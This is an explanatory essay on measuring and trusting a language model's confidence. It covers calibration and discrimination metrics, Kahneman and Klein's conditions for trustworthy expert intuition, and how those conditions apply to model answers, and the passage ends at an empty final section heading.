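# When a language model's intuitive confidence should be trusted

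## What a model's confidence is and how it is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its confidence is any measure of how likely its answer is to be right. Some measures come from probabilities that the program computes as it writes. The model can also state its confidence in the text, as when a user asks what year a treaty came into force and the model gives a year and adds that it is 90% sure. Psychologists have long asked when to trust an expert's quick judgment, and the same question applies to a model that answers at once.

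A user deciding whether to act on that 90% might want about nine in ten of the answers marked 90% to be right. The user might also want answers marked 90% to be right more often than answers marked 70%. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other, and both are separate from how well it answers in general. The figure alone is of little use because models nearly always give high numbers. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) reports that the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the items in one large collection of benchmark questions.

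### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" may get nearly all of the probability. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

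Developers build language models in two main stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. It has not been trained as an assistant, so researchers usually get answers from it by putting a few sample questions and answers before the real question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward results that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

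Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The same report gives a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without this step answered "sugar cube" and then explained each line to fit that answer. A system that wrote out its steps considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee bean".

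The sugar-cube answer is intuitive in the sense used here because the model gave it without worked reasoning. Intuitive confidence is how sure a model says or otherwise shows it is when it answers this way. "Intuitive" refers only to how the model answers and implies nothing about feelings. The model still does computation, since every token takes a full pass through the network.

### Kinds of confidence

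The simplest measure of a model's confidence is token probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability the model gives to "B" is a natural score for its confidence in that answer. Free-form answers are harder to score, because a model can split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when it is certain of the city.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's semantic confidence by asking it the same question 50 times, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, in whatever wording, semantic confidence is 70%.

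Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings scatter. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it as a procedure with three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this test.
3. Add up the probability p of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

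In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. An entropy of zero would mean that every answer had the same meaning. Unlike semantic confidence, entropy also depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If six answers in ten agree, semantic confidence is 60% regardless of the other four, but entropy is 0.67 if those four agree with one another and 1.23 if they all differ.

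Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also tested a version that counts the answers in each group, so it needs no access to probabilities. It did about as well as the original. Both versions can miss errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, and its entropy will then be close to zero. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and flagged a sound answer as doubtful.

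All of these are internal signals, measured from a model's probabilities or from the activations inside its network. Stated confidence is text that the model produces token by token, like any other phrase, and nothing in that process forces a stated "90%" to match the probability of the answer. Stated values also bunch together. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the model Qwen3-32B to classify the sentiment of short texts. It stated only eight distinct confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of the classifications received exactly 95%. A user who wants to set aside the least confident classifications therefore has few thresholds to choose from. Setting aside 23.6% of them gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required setting aside 39.7%, because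 no confidence value lay in between.

Finally, readers respond to a model's tone, such as whether it hedges, expresses doubt or declines to answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people explanations that opened with wording such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure" and asked how likely the model's answer was to be right. Both the wording and the length of the explanations strongly affected these estimates. People trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read them. The models in that study are now old, but the finding is mostly about readers.

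An ordinary user can see a model's tone and ask it to state its confidence. Only some developers can see token probabilities; Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services whose interfaces do not return them. Reading activations requires access to the model itself. A user can approximate semantic confidence by asking the same question in several fresh conversations and counting how often each answer appears. The choice of measure matters because the kinds of confidence often disagree, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the published reports for nine recent model families and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of whether confidence matched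 accuracy.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration can therefore be judged only over a set of answers.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, often ten bands of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers:

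ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bands, n is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a plain meaning. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence:

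AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Ties get half credit, as *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* sets out. This matters for language models because they repeat the same few confidence values, so many answers tie. Across the 30 combinations of task and model that Farquhar and colleagues tried, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy that ignored meaning averaged 0.691.

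The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a model gets the lowest expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 0.80 gives an expected score of 0.160, while stating 0.99 gives 0.196. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

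A model can be more accurate than another without being better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models by the Brier score, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Ten answers from two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets eight right. Model A's stated confidence is 80% on every answer. Model B's is 99% on its eight right answers and 90% on its two wrong ones.

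| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 8 right answers | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence on the 2 wrong answers | 80% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.172 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |

Model A's average confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. All 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.160.

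Model B ranks all 16 pairs correctly. Its average confidence is 97.2% and its accuracy is 80%, a gap that gives an ECE of 0.172. This calculation puts all ten answers in one band, from 90% to 100%, because each band includes its lower edge, as in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022). Guo and colleagues include the upper edge instead, as does *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026). Any answer at exactly 90% then falls into the band below, and Model B's ECE becomes 0.188. Stated confidence is so often a round number that the choice of edge can change a published result.

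The two models have almost the same Brier score, for opposite reasons. In a formula due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, the score equals calibration error minus resolution plus the uncertainty of the questions. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between answers given different confidence. The uncertainty term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 for both models. Model A has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so its score is 0.160. Model B has a calibration error of 0.162 because its confidence numbers are badly chosen, and a resolution of 0.160 because they separate right answers from wrong ones, so its score is 0.162.

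Model A's confidence is useful for decisions about the whole batch. A user can expect two errors in ten, so relying on the answers is worthwhile only if an error does less than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. The confidence doesn't help find the errors, so the user has to check all ten answers to catch them.

A user who knows that 90% from Model B is a warning checks the two answers marked 90% and finds both mistakes. A user who takes the numbers literally, and acts on any answer marked 90% or above, acts on both mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rightly argue that two models with the same accuracy are not interchangeable if one of them flags its errors. But they attribute the difference to calibration, and Model A is perfectly calibrated yet flags none of its errors.

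Model B's fault is also easier to repair. A user with a record of past answers can replace each stated confidence with the accuracy of the answers given at that confidence, though ten answers would be far too few to rely on. This can't help Model A, because it stated 80% for all ten answers and any rule would change them all to the same new number. Real models can come close to this extreme. *Screen Before You Interpret* found that Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of items and had an AUROC of 0.498.

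Signals with similar ECEs can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and an internal signal. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, yet agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal.

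Rescaling a model's confidence can improve its calibration without improving how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had ECEs between 0.16 and 0.27. A rescaling fitted on separate questions reduced these to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.53 and 0.60 before rescaling, and no rescaling that keeps answers in the same order can raise it.

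## When the intuition of human experts can be trusted

Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied when people's intuitive confidence should be trusted. For example, how much should we trust a fire captain who orders a crew out of a building on a hunch, or an interviewer who feels certain that a candidate will do well? For decades, some psychologists kept finding experts whose quick judgments were remarkably good, while others kept finding experienced professionals who did worse than a simple formula.

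Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists from opposite sides of this divide, worked together for several years to find out where each side was right. They had expected to argue, but their article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), is subtitled "A Failure to Disagree". They conclude that an expert's feeling of certainty is an unreliable guide, and that it is safer to ask whether the expert's field is regular enough to learn and whether the expert has had a real chance to learn it.

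### Two traditions

Gary Klein belongs to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, which mostly studies experts at work and grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters quickly pick out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider the best moves. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a chess master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on the board.

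Klein and his colleagues found something similar in fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to choose between two. They imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If they saw a flaw, they changed the plan, and they turned to another option only when they couldn't easily fix the first.

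Another study in this tradition looked at nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Interviewers went back over particular cases with them and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

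Daniel Kahneman comes from the other tradition, known as heuristics and biases, whose researchers mostly run controlled experiments and look for errors. Their scepticism goes back to a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

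Kahneman read the book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew how each candidate would turn out. Figures from the officer school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

The two traditions also hold experts to different standards. Klein's colleagues usually compare a professional with the best people in the same field. Kahneman's colleagues prefer to compare the professional with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information, which is much harder to match. An experienced clinician can be more accurate than a novice but less accurate than the formula, so some of the apparent conflict comes from the different standards.

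### Recognition and its two conditions

Both authors accept Herbert Simon's definition that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as anyone who notices that a friend looks tired.

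Recognition of this kind can be skilled only under two conditions:

1. The environment must be valid. There must be stable relationships between cues that someone could objectively identify and what happens next. The expert need not be able to name the cues.
2. The expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. This takes prolonged practice, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

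Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, because a building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs. Picking individual stocks doesn't meet it, because if public information could predict how a stock will do, the price would already reflect it. Even over a long career, a trader therefore has no such signs to learn from.

Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class as stock picking. Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task itself. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

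This conclusion may be too hasty, because feedback on long-term forecasts is also late, sparse and ambiguous, as the two authors point out elsewhere in the article. Tetlock's experts therefore didn't meet the second condition either, and his result alone can't show which unmet condition caused their poor forecasts. The result also doesn't apply to all forecasting of world events. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) counts "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, among the few groups whose confidence matches their accuracy.

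A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Poker and bridge are highly valid because a skilled player can learn to identify bets that are favourable on average, although any one of them may lose. In stock picking, people can't learn from practice which bets are good.

The second condition can also fail on its own. Kahneman and Klein give the case of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Steel and fire behave regularly enough, but the crew had never had the chance to learn what fire does to unshielded supports. Some skills take much less practice than chess mastery, which takes 10,000 hours by one estimate. A child, for example, learns to tell dogs from cats from far fewer than thousands of examples.

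### Misleading feedback and uneven skill

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked environments" for settings where people are likely to develop wrong intuitions. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his predictions came true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

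A less dramatic version occurred in an outpatient clinic. *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order one for every patient who had it. The X-rays gave them accurate feedback, but only about the patients they chose to X-ray, so they never learned about the cases they missed. As a result, the signs they came to favour predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs found across all the cases.

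James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on a wide range of occupations in 1992 and sorted them by whether experienced people performed well.

| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
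| On both lists | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau then looked for features of the work that distinguished the two lists. He found predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback, much as Kahneman and Klein did. He added that it helps if the thing being judged is stable, like a soil sample, rather than changing, like a stock market. Most of the occupations on the second list involve predicting what people will do.

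The last row of the table matters most for deciding whom to trust. It describes what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but have no skill at others that look similar. An auditor may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much weaker with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced.

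Kahneman and Klein believe that this unevenness is typical. It also leads to overconfidence, because professionals who succeed at one task have good reason to feel competent, and that feeling carries over to other tasks. Neither they nor onlookers can easily see where their skill ends.

### Why simple formulas often do better

Later research supported Meehl's basic finding, but the results were less one-sided. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts with mechanical rules, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8. The other 65 showed no difference.

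Kahneman and Klein disagree with the many readers who have taken such results as proof that experts are incompetent. The tasks in these studies were mostly noisy or very complex. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the experts. The studies did not show clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. People generally find simple and valid cues where they exist, given enough experience and quick feedback.

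Formulas do better than human experts when the cues are weak. Statistical analysis is more likely to detect a weak cue, and a formula then applies it the same way every time, whereas people often reach different conclusions when given the same case twice.

Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using personality test profiles with 11 scales; the data covered 861 patients. For each clinician, he built a formula that predicted that clinician's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula was based only on the clinician's judgments, so the only plausible explanation is that it left out the clinician's random variation. A later meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Hogarth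 found that consistency accounted for much of the general advantage of formulas over people.

Formulas also outperform people at the opposite extreme, in environments so predictable that people err only when their attention lapses. Kahneman and Klein give the example of automatic trains at airports.

### Why a confident feeling is weak evidence

People often have compelling intuitions about things they have no skill in. Shane Frederick's well-known puzzle easily produces one. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. About half of students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard get it wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

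A wrong intuitive answer comes to mind just as a right one does, quickly, without alternatives and with no indication of where it came from. Kahneman and Klein conclude that there is "no subjective marker" that distinguishes correct intuitions from those that a crude mental shortcut produces. People can check the answer, but checking takes effort and they often skip it.

They also say that confidence often depends more on how well the pieces of evidence fit together than on how good the evidence is. Suppose three people tell an employer the same flattering story about a candidate, and all of them heard it from the candidate. The employer feels sure because the accounts agree, even though they come from a single source who is not neutral. Evidence that is repetitive and flimsy tends to produce too much confidence.

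Kahneman and Klein claim only that the correlation between confidence and accuracy "is not consistently high", not that confidence is worthless. They also agree that most everyday intuitions are sound. But they argue that a strong feeling isn't enough to show that a particular judgment deserves trust, so an outsider should look at the environment and at the judge's history of learning it.

Kahneman and Klein note that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error appear to know the limits of their expertise better than other experts do. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, for example, typically resist requests for judgments outside their field.

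They reconcile this with the rest of the argument by distinguishing two abilities. An expert can often notice that a case is unusual, because recognition works on facts about the outside world. To tell whether a hunch came from skill or from a shortcut, the expert would have to recognise a pattern in their own mind, and people do not seem to be good at that.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

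Weather forecasters provide a strong test of the claim that confidence is unreliable, because they state their confidence as a number every day. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, this makes meteorology the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail.

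Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable (meteorologists' word for calibrated) probabilities for both rain and temperature. A review of research up to 1980, whose summary appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), found the forecasters "quite well calibrated" and most other people overconfident, especially on hard questions. When people in such studies gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, it fell outside them 20 to 50% of the time.

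An experiment in St. Louis shows how narrow the forecasters' skill can be. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 working forecasters over one winter. Each set included the chance of rain or snow at five particular gauges, which is close to the forecast they issued to the public, and the chance of rain or snow at any of 20 gauges across the area, which they did not normally forecast.

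| | Average forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| At a given gauge (average of five) | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| Somewhere in the area | 24.0% | 33.2% |

The forecasts for single gauges were nearly perfect on average. They were also accurate at each level of probability, except that they tended to be slightly too high when the chance of rain was low and slightly too low when it was high. The area forecasts were far too low. In 689 of the 771 sets, the forecasters gave the whole area the same probability as the gauge most likely to get rain, as if the two questions were the same. In 59 sets they gave the area a lower probability, which can't be right, since rain at any one gauge counts as rain in the area.

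The same forecasters made both kinds of forecast for the same weather, with written definitions of both quantities in front of them. The main difference was practice. The official record came from a single gauge, so in their daily work they learned how good their point forecasts were but got no feedback on area forecasts. Winkler and Murphy suggest that feedback and experience might correct the error.

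A later analysis, *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, found the Weather Service's rain forecasts relatively well calibrated but "lacking to some degree" in discrimination, the ability to separate wet days from dry ones. Some of that weakness was presumably unavoidable, because an honest forecaster has to give two days the same probability of rain if the available signs don't distinguish them.

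Physicians show roughly the opposite pattern. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009, reprinted from 1981) studied physicians as they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predict it. Their estimates were too high but still informative, like those of Model B in the worked example above.

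Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* cites a study in which only 20% of patients had pneumonia when their doctors were 88% confident of it. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a book's figure of about 15% when doctors said 90%. Both are popular, second-hand accounts and their figures differ slightly, so the exact size of the doctors' overestimate is uncertain.

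Newer surveys find errors in the same direction. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) surveyed 553 American practitioners, who consistently overestimated the chance of disease in four written scenarios. According to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, fully qualified physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive X-ray, where the evidence supports 46 to 65%, and at 50% after a negative one, where it supports 10 to 19%. Long experience evidently doesn't prevent such errors. The 414 doctors in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* had practised for 17 years on average, but their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, where the evidence supported 0.2%.

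Caution may explain part of this, because missing a case of pneumonia usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A physician may therefore say "90%" and mean that the patient needs treatment. Physicians act on their estimates, but Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that they differed greatly in how probable pneumonia had to be before they treated a patient as having it. This explanation does not fit the St. Louis forecasters, who had no obvious reason to bias one kind of forecast and not the other.

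### What feedback trains

A better explanation is that feedback on answers improves the answers, but professionals need feedback on their stated probabilities to learn how confident to be. A physician who sees an X-ray learns whether the diagnosis was right, but can't learn whether 90% was the right level of confidence without having written that number down and kept a record. A chess player who loses learns something about the moves, but usually never stated a probability.

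The second kind is harder to get, because calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. A forecaster has to look back over all the days given a 30% chance of rain and count how often it rained. Weather services keep this kind of record.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared two kinds of feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Before the later sessions, some learned only what had happened, while others received an analysis of their performance, such as how well calibrated they had been. Only those who received the analysis changed how they used the probability scale. Benson and Önkal report that they switched from finely graded numbers to round ones, and that those who saw their calibration or resolution also used fewer different values.

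Feedback on people's probabilities can quickly improve their calibration. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people feedback on their calibration after each session of questions, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round. This suggests that people mostly learned to shift their numbers up or down, which, like rescaling a model's confidence, doesn't change the ranking of answers. The improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

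Experts' confidence, like their other skills, can be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. In *Receiver operating characteristic analysis of diagnostic skill*, 56 paediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chance that a chest X-ray or a throat culture would come back positive. For X-rays, doctors with more training were better calibrated and better at telling positive cases from negative ones. For throat cultures, calibration did not consistently improve with training, even though the study included more cultures than X-rays and about a third of each came back positive.

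## How the conditions for expert intuition apply to a language model

A language model has never fought a fire or waited for a patient's X-ray. But it has learned from an enormous number of examples, and when it answers at once it does so without worked reasoning. It is therefore tempting to apply Kahneman and Klein's conditions to models as well as to people. The argument has five steps:

1. Skilled intuition is recognition, which people learn from examples.
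2. A model's immediate answers also rest on patterns learned from examples.
3. Recognition is reliable only in a valid environment, after practice with good feedback.
4. So a model's immediate answers deserve trust in regular subjects that it has practised.
5. So its confidence is informative in those subjects.

Steps 1 and 3 are Kahneman and Klein's claims about people. Step 2 needs separate support, and step 4 depends on what "environment" and "feedback" mean for a model. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4.

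### Learning from examples

In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun (2024) argues that training on text gives a model something like human intuition. People mostly gain intuition through repeated experience, and training supplies repeated experience on a vast scale. Sun thinks that a great many sentences from different sources can together capture an intuition that a single sentence may not.

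An experiment on older models provides similar evidence. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models 150 new puzzles in the style of the bat-and-ball problem. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. A version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 80% of the puzzles and the right answer to 5%. GPT-4 got 88% right even when told to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation.

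The researchers then showed GPT-3 some solved puzzles before each new one. Its accuracy rose from 12% to 92% after seven examples on the doubling puzzles, and from zero to about 78% after 30 on the bat-and-ball puzzles. This shows that exposure to examples can improve a model's immediate answers, which is all Step 2 requires, although examples in a prompt don't change the network as training does. Hagendorff and colleagues are careful not to equate the model's processes with human thought.

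### Regularity in the world and regularity in text

A nurse learns on the ward, an environment where signs of illness appear before the outcomes. A model learns about the world mostly from what people have written, so regularity matters in both the world and the text. The world is regular when stable facts or rules determine the answer to a question, and text is regular when writers keep giving the same answer. A model can learn an answer from regular text, but that answer will be right only if the writers were right.

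In pre-training, a language model gets feedback when the training software compares its prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows. This feedback is immediate, unambiguous and very plentiful, and few human experts have practised under such good conditions. But it only shows which word the writer used, not whether the writer was right. If a text contains a wrong date, training moves the model towards the wrong date. Post-training adds feedback on whole answers, including some on whether they are correct.

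Language models learn from descriptions, and Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, think this matters a great deal. If an analyst sums up an insurer's table of claims in a sentence, the sentence leaves out most of the figures, and no model trained on the sentence can recover them. They prove this from a standard result in information theory that processing a description can't add information about the thing described. All three work for a company that is developing a rival type of model. Sun sees no good reason to separate language from the "real" world, because people's own experience is partly linguistic.

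The proof is sound, but it applies only to what the descriptions omit. That is a serious problem for a particular insurer's claims, which nobody published, but not for facts that people write down often and correctly.

### Four test cases

The table applies the two kinds of regularity to four questions that a user might ask.

| Question | The world | The text | Likely immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
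| What is the capital of France? | Regular | Regular and true | Right |
| What is 4,816,273 × 7,305,918? | Perfectly regular | Probably never contains this product | Roughly the right size, with wrong digits |
| Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | Regular | Often regular but false | Wrong, if the model learned the myth |
| Will this share be worth more next month? | Irregular | No reliable pattern | Right about half the time |

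The capital city fits the analogy without any adjustment. Capitals rarely change, and countless writers name them correctly.

Multiplying two seven-digit numbers shows that a regular world isn't enough for reliable intuition. Kahneman and Klein use a much easier multiplication, 17 × 24, as an example of a task for deliberate thought. There are about 81 trillion ways to pair two seven-digit numbers, so a model can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of the products. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had small models answer multiplication problems immediately. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right with pairs of two-digit numbers, but only 0.8% when one number had three digits and the other four.

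Larger models have had the same trouble. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models of the time on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Without extended reasoning, the models added very well but multiplied very poorly. Extended reasoning improved their results but took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

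Even so, parts of a product are recognisable. Rounding gives the size, here about 35 trillion, and the last digit must be 4 because 3 × 8 = 24. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that models may find the first digit by rounding. The middle digits depend on many smaller products and carries, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that models have particular trouble with them. Bolton and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, had an average error of 1.1%. When its tens digit was wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance.

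People have similar partial intuitions. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, imagines a shopper who expects a bill of about $100 and is told the total is $2,376.53. The shopper knows at once that something is wrong, but couldn't have sensed the exact total. Similarly, a model can have good grounds for confidence in the approximate size of the result of a multiplication, but not in all 14 digits.

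Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or misleading. Popular misconceptions create a wicked environment in this original sense, because a model trained on many repetitions of a myth gets consistent feedback that reinforces the wrong answer. Neither asking the model repeatedly nor measuring semantic entropy will expose the error, since the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. But famous misconceptions also attract many corrections, which a model can learn too. The more dangerous errors are probably obscure ones that writers copy from one another and nobody corrects.

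GPT-4 mostly avoided the tempting wrong answers to the puzzles in Hagendorff and colleagues' study. That is only limited reassurance here, because anyone can solve those puzzles by reasoning, but reasoning alone can't reveal that a widely copied date is wrong.

False text can also mislead a model when it answers. In an exploratory result from *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between AI systems, reading an incorrect statement before answering raised models' average stated confidence from 45.5 to 69.2 out of 100. Their accuracy barely changed, from 32.5% to 34.0%. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar effect in people, called anchoring. People estimate a far higher average price for German cars if a question first mentions $100,000 than if it first mentions $30,000. They are usually confident in these estimates and deny that the first figure influenced them.

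The share price example is the reverse of the misconception example. Practice can't make a model skilled at forecasting share prices, any more than it does for human traders. But suppose that the shares are equally likely to rise or fall, and that the model states 50% confidence in every forecast. Half of its forecasts will be right, so it is perfectly calibrated, even though its answers are no better than coin tosses and its confidence doesn't separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

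### From good answers to informative confidence

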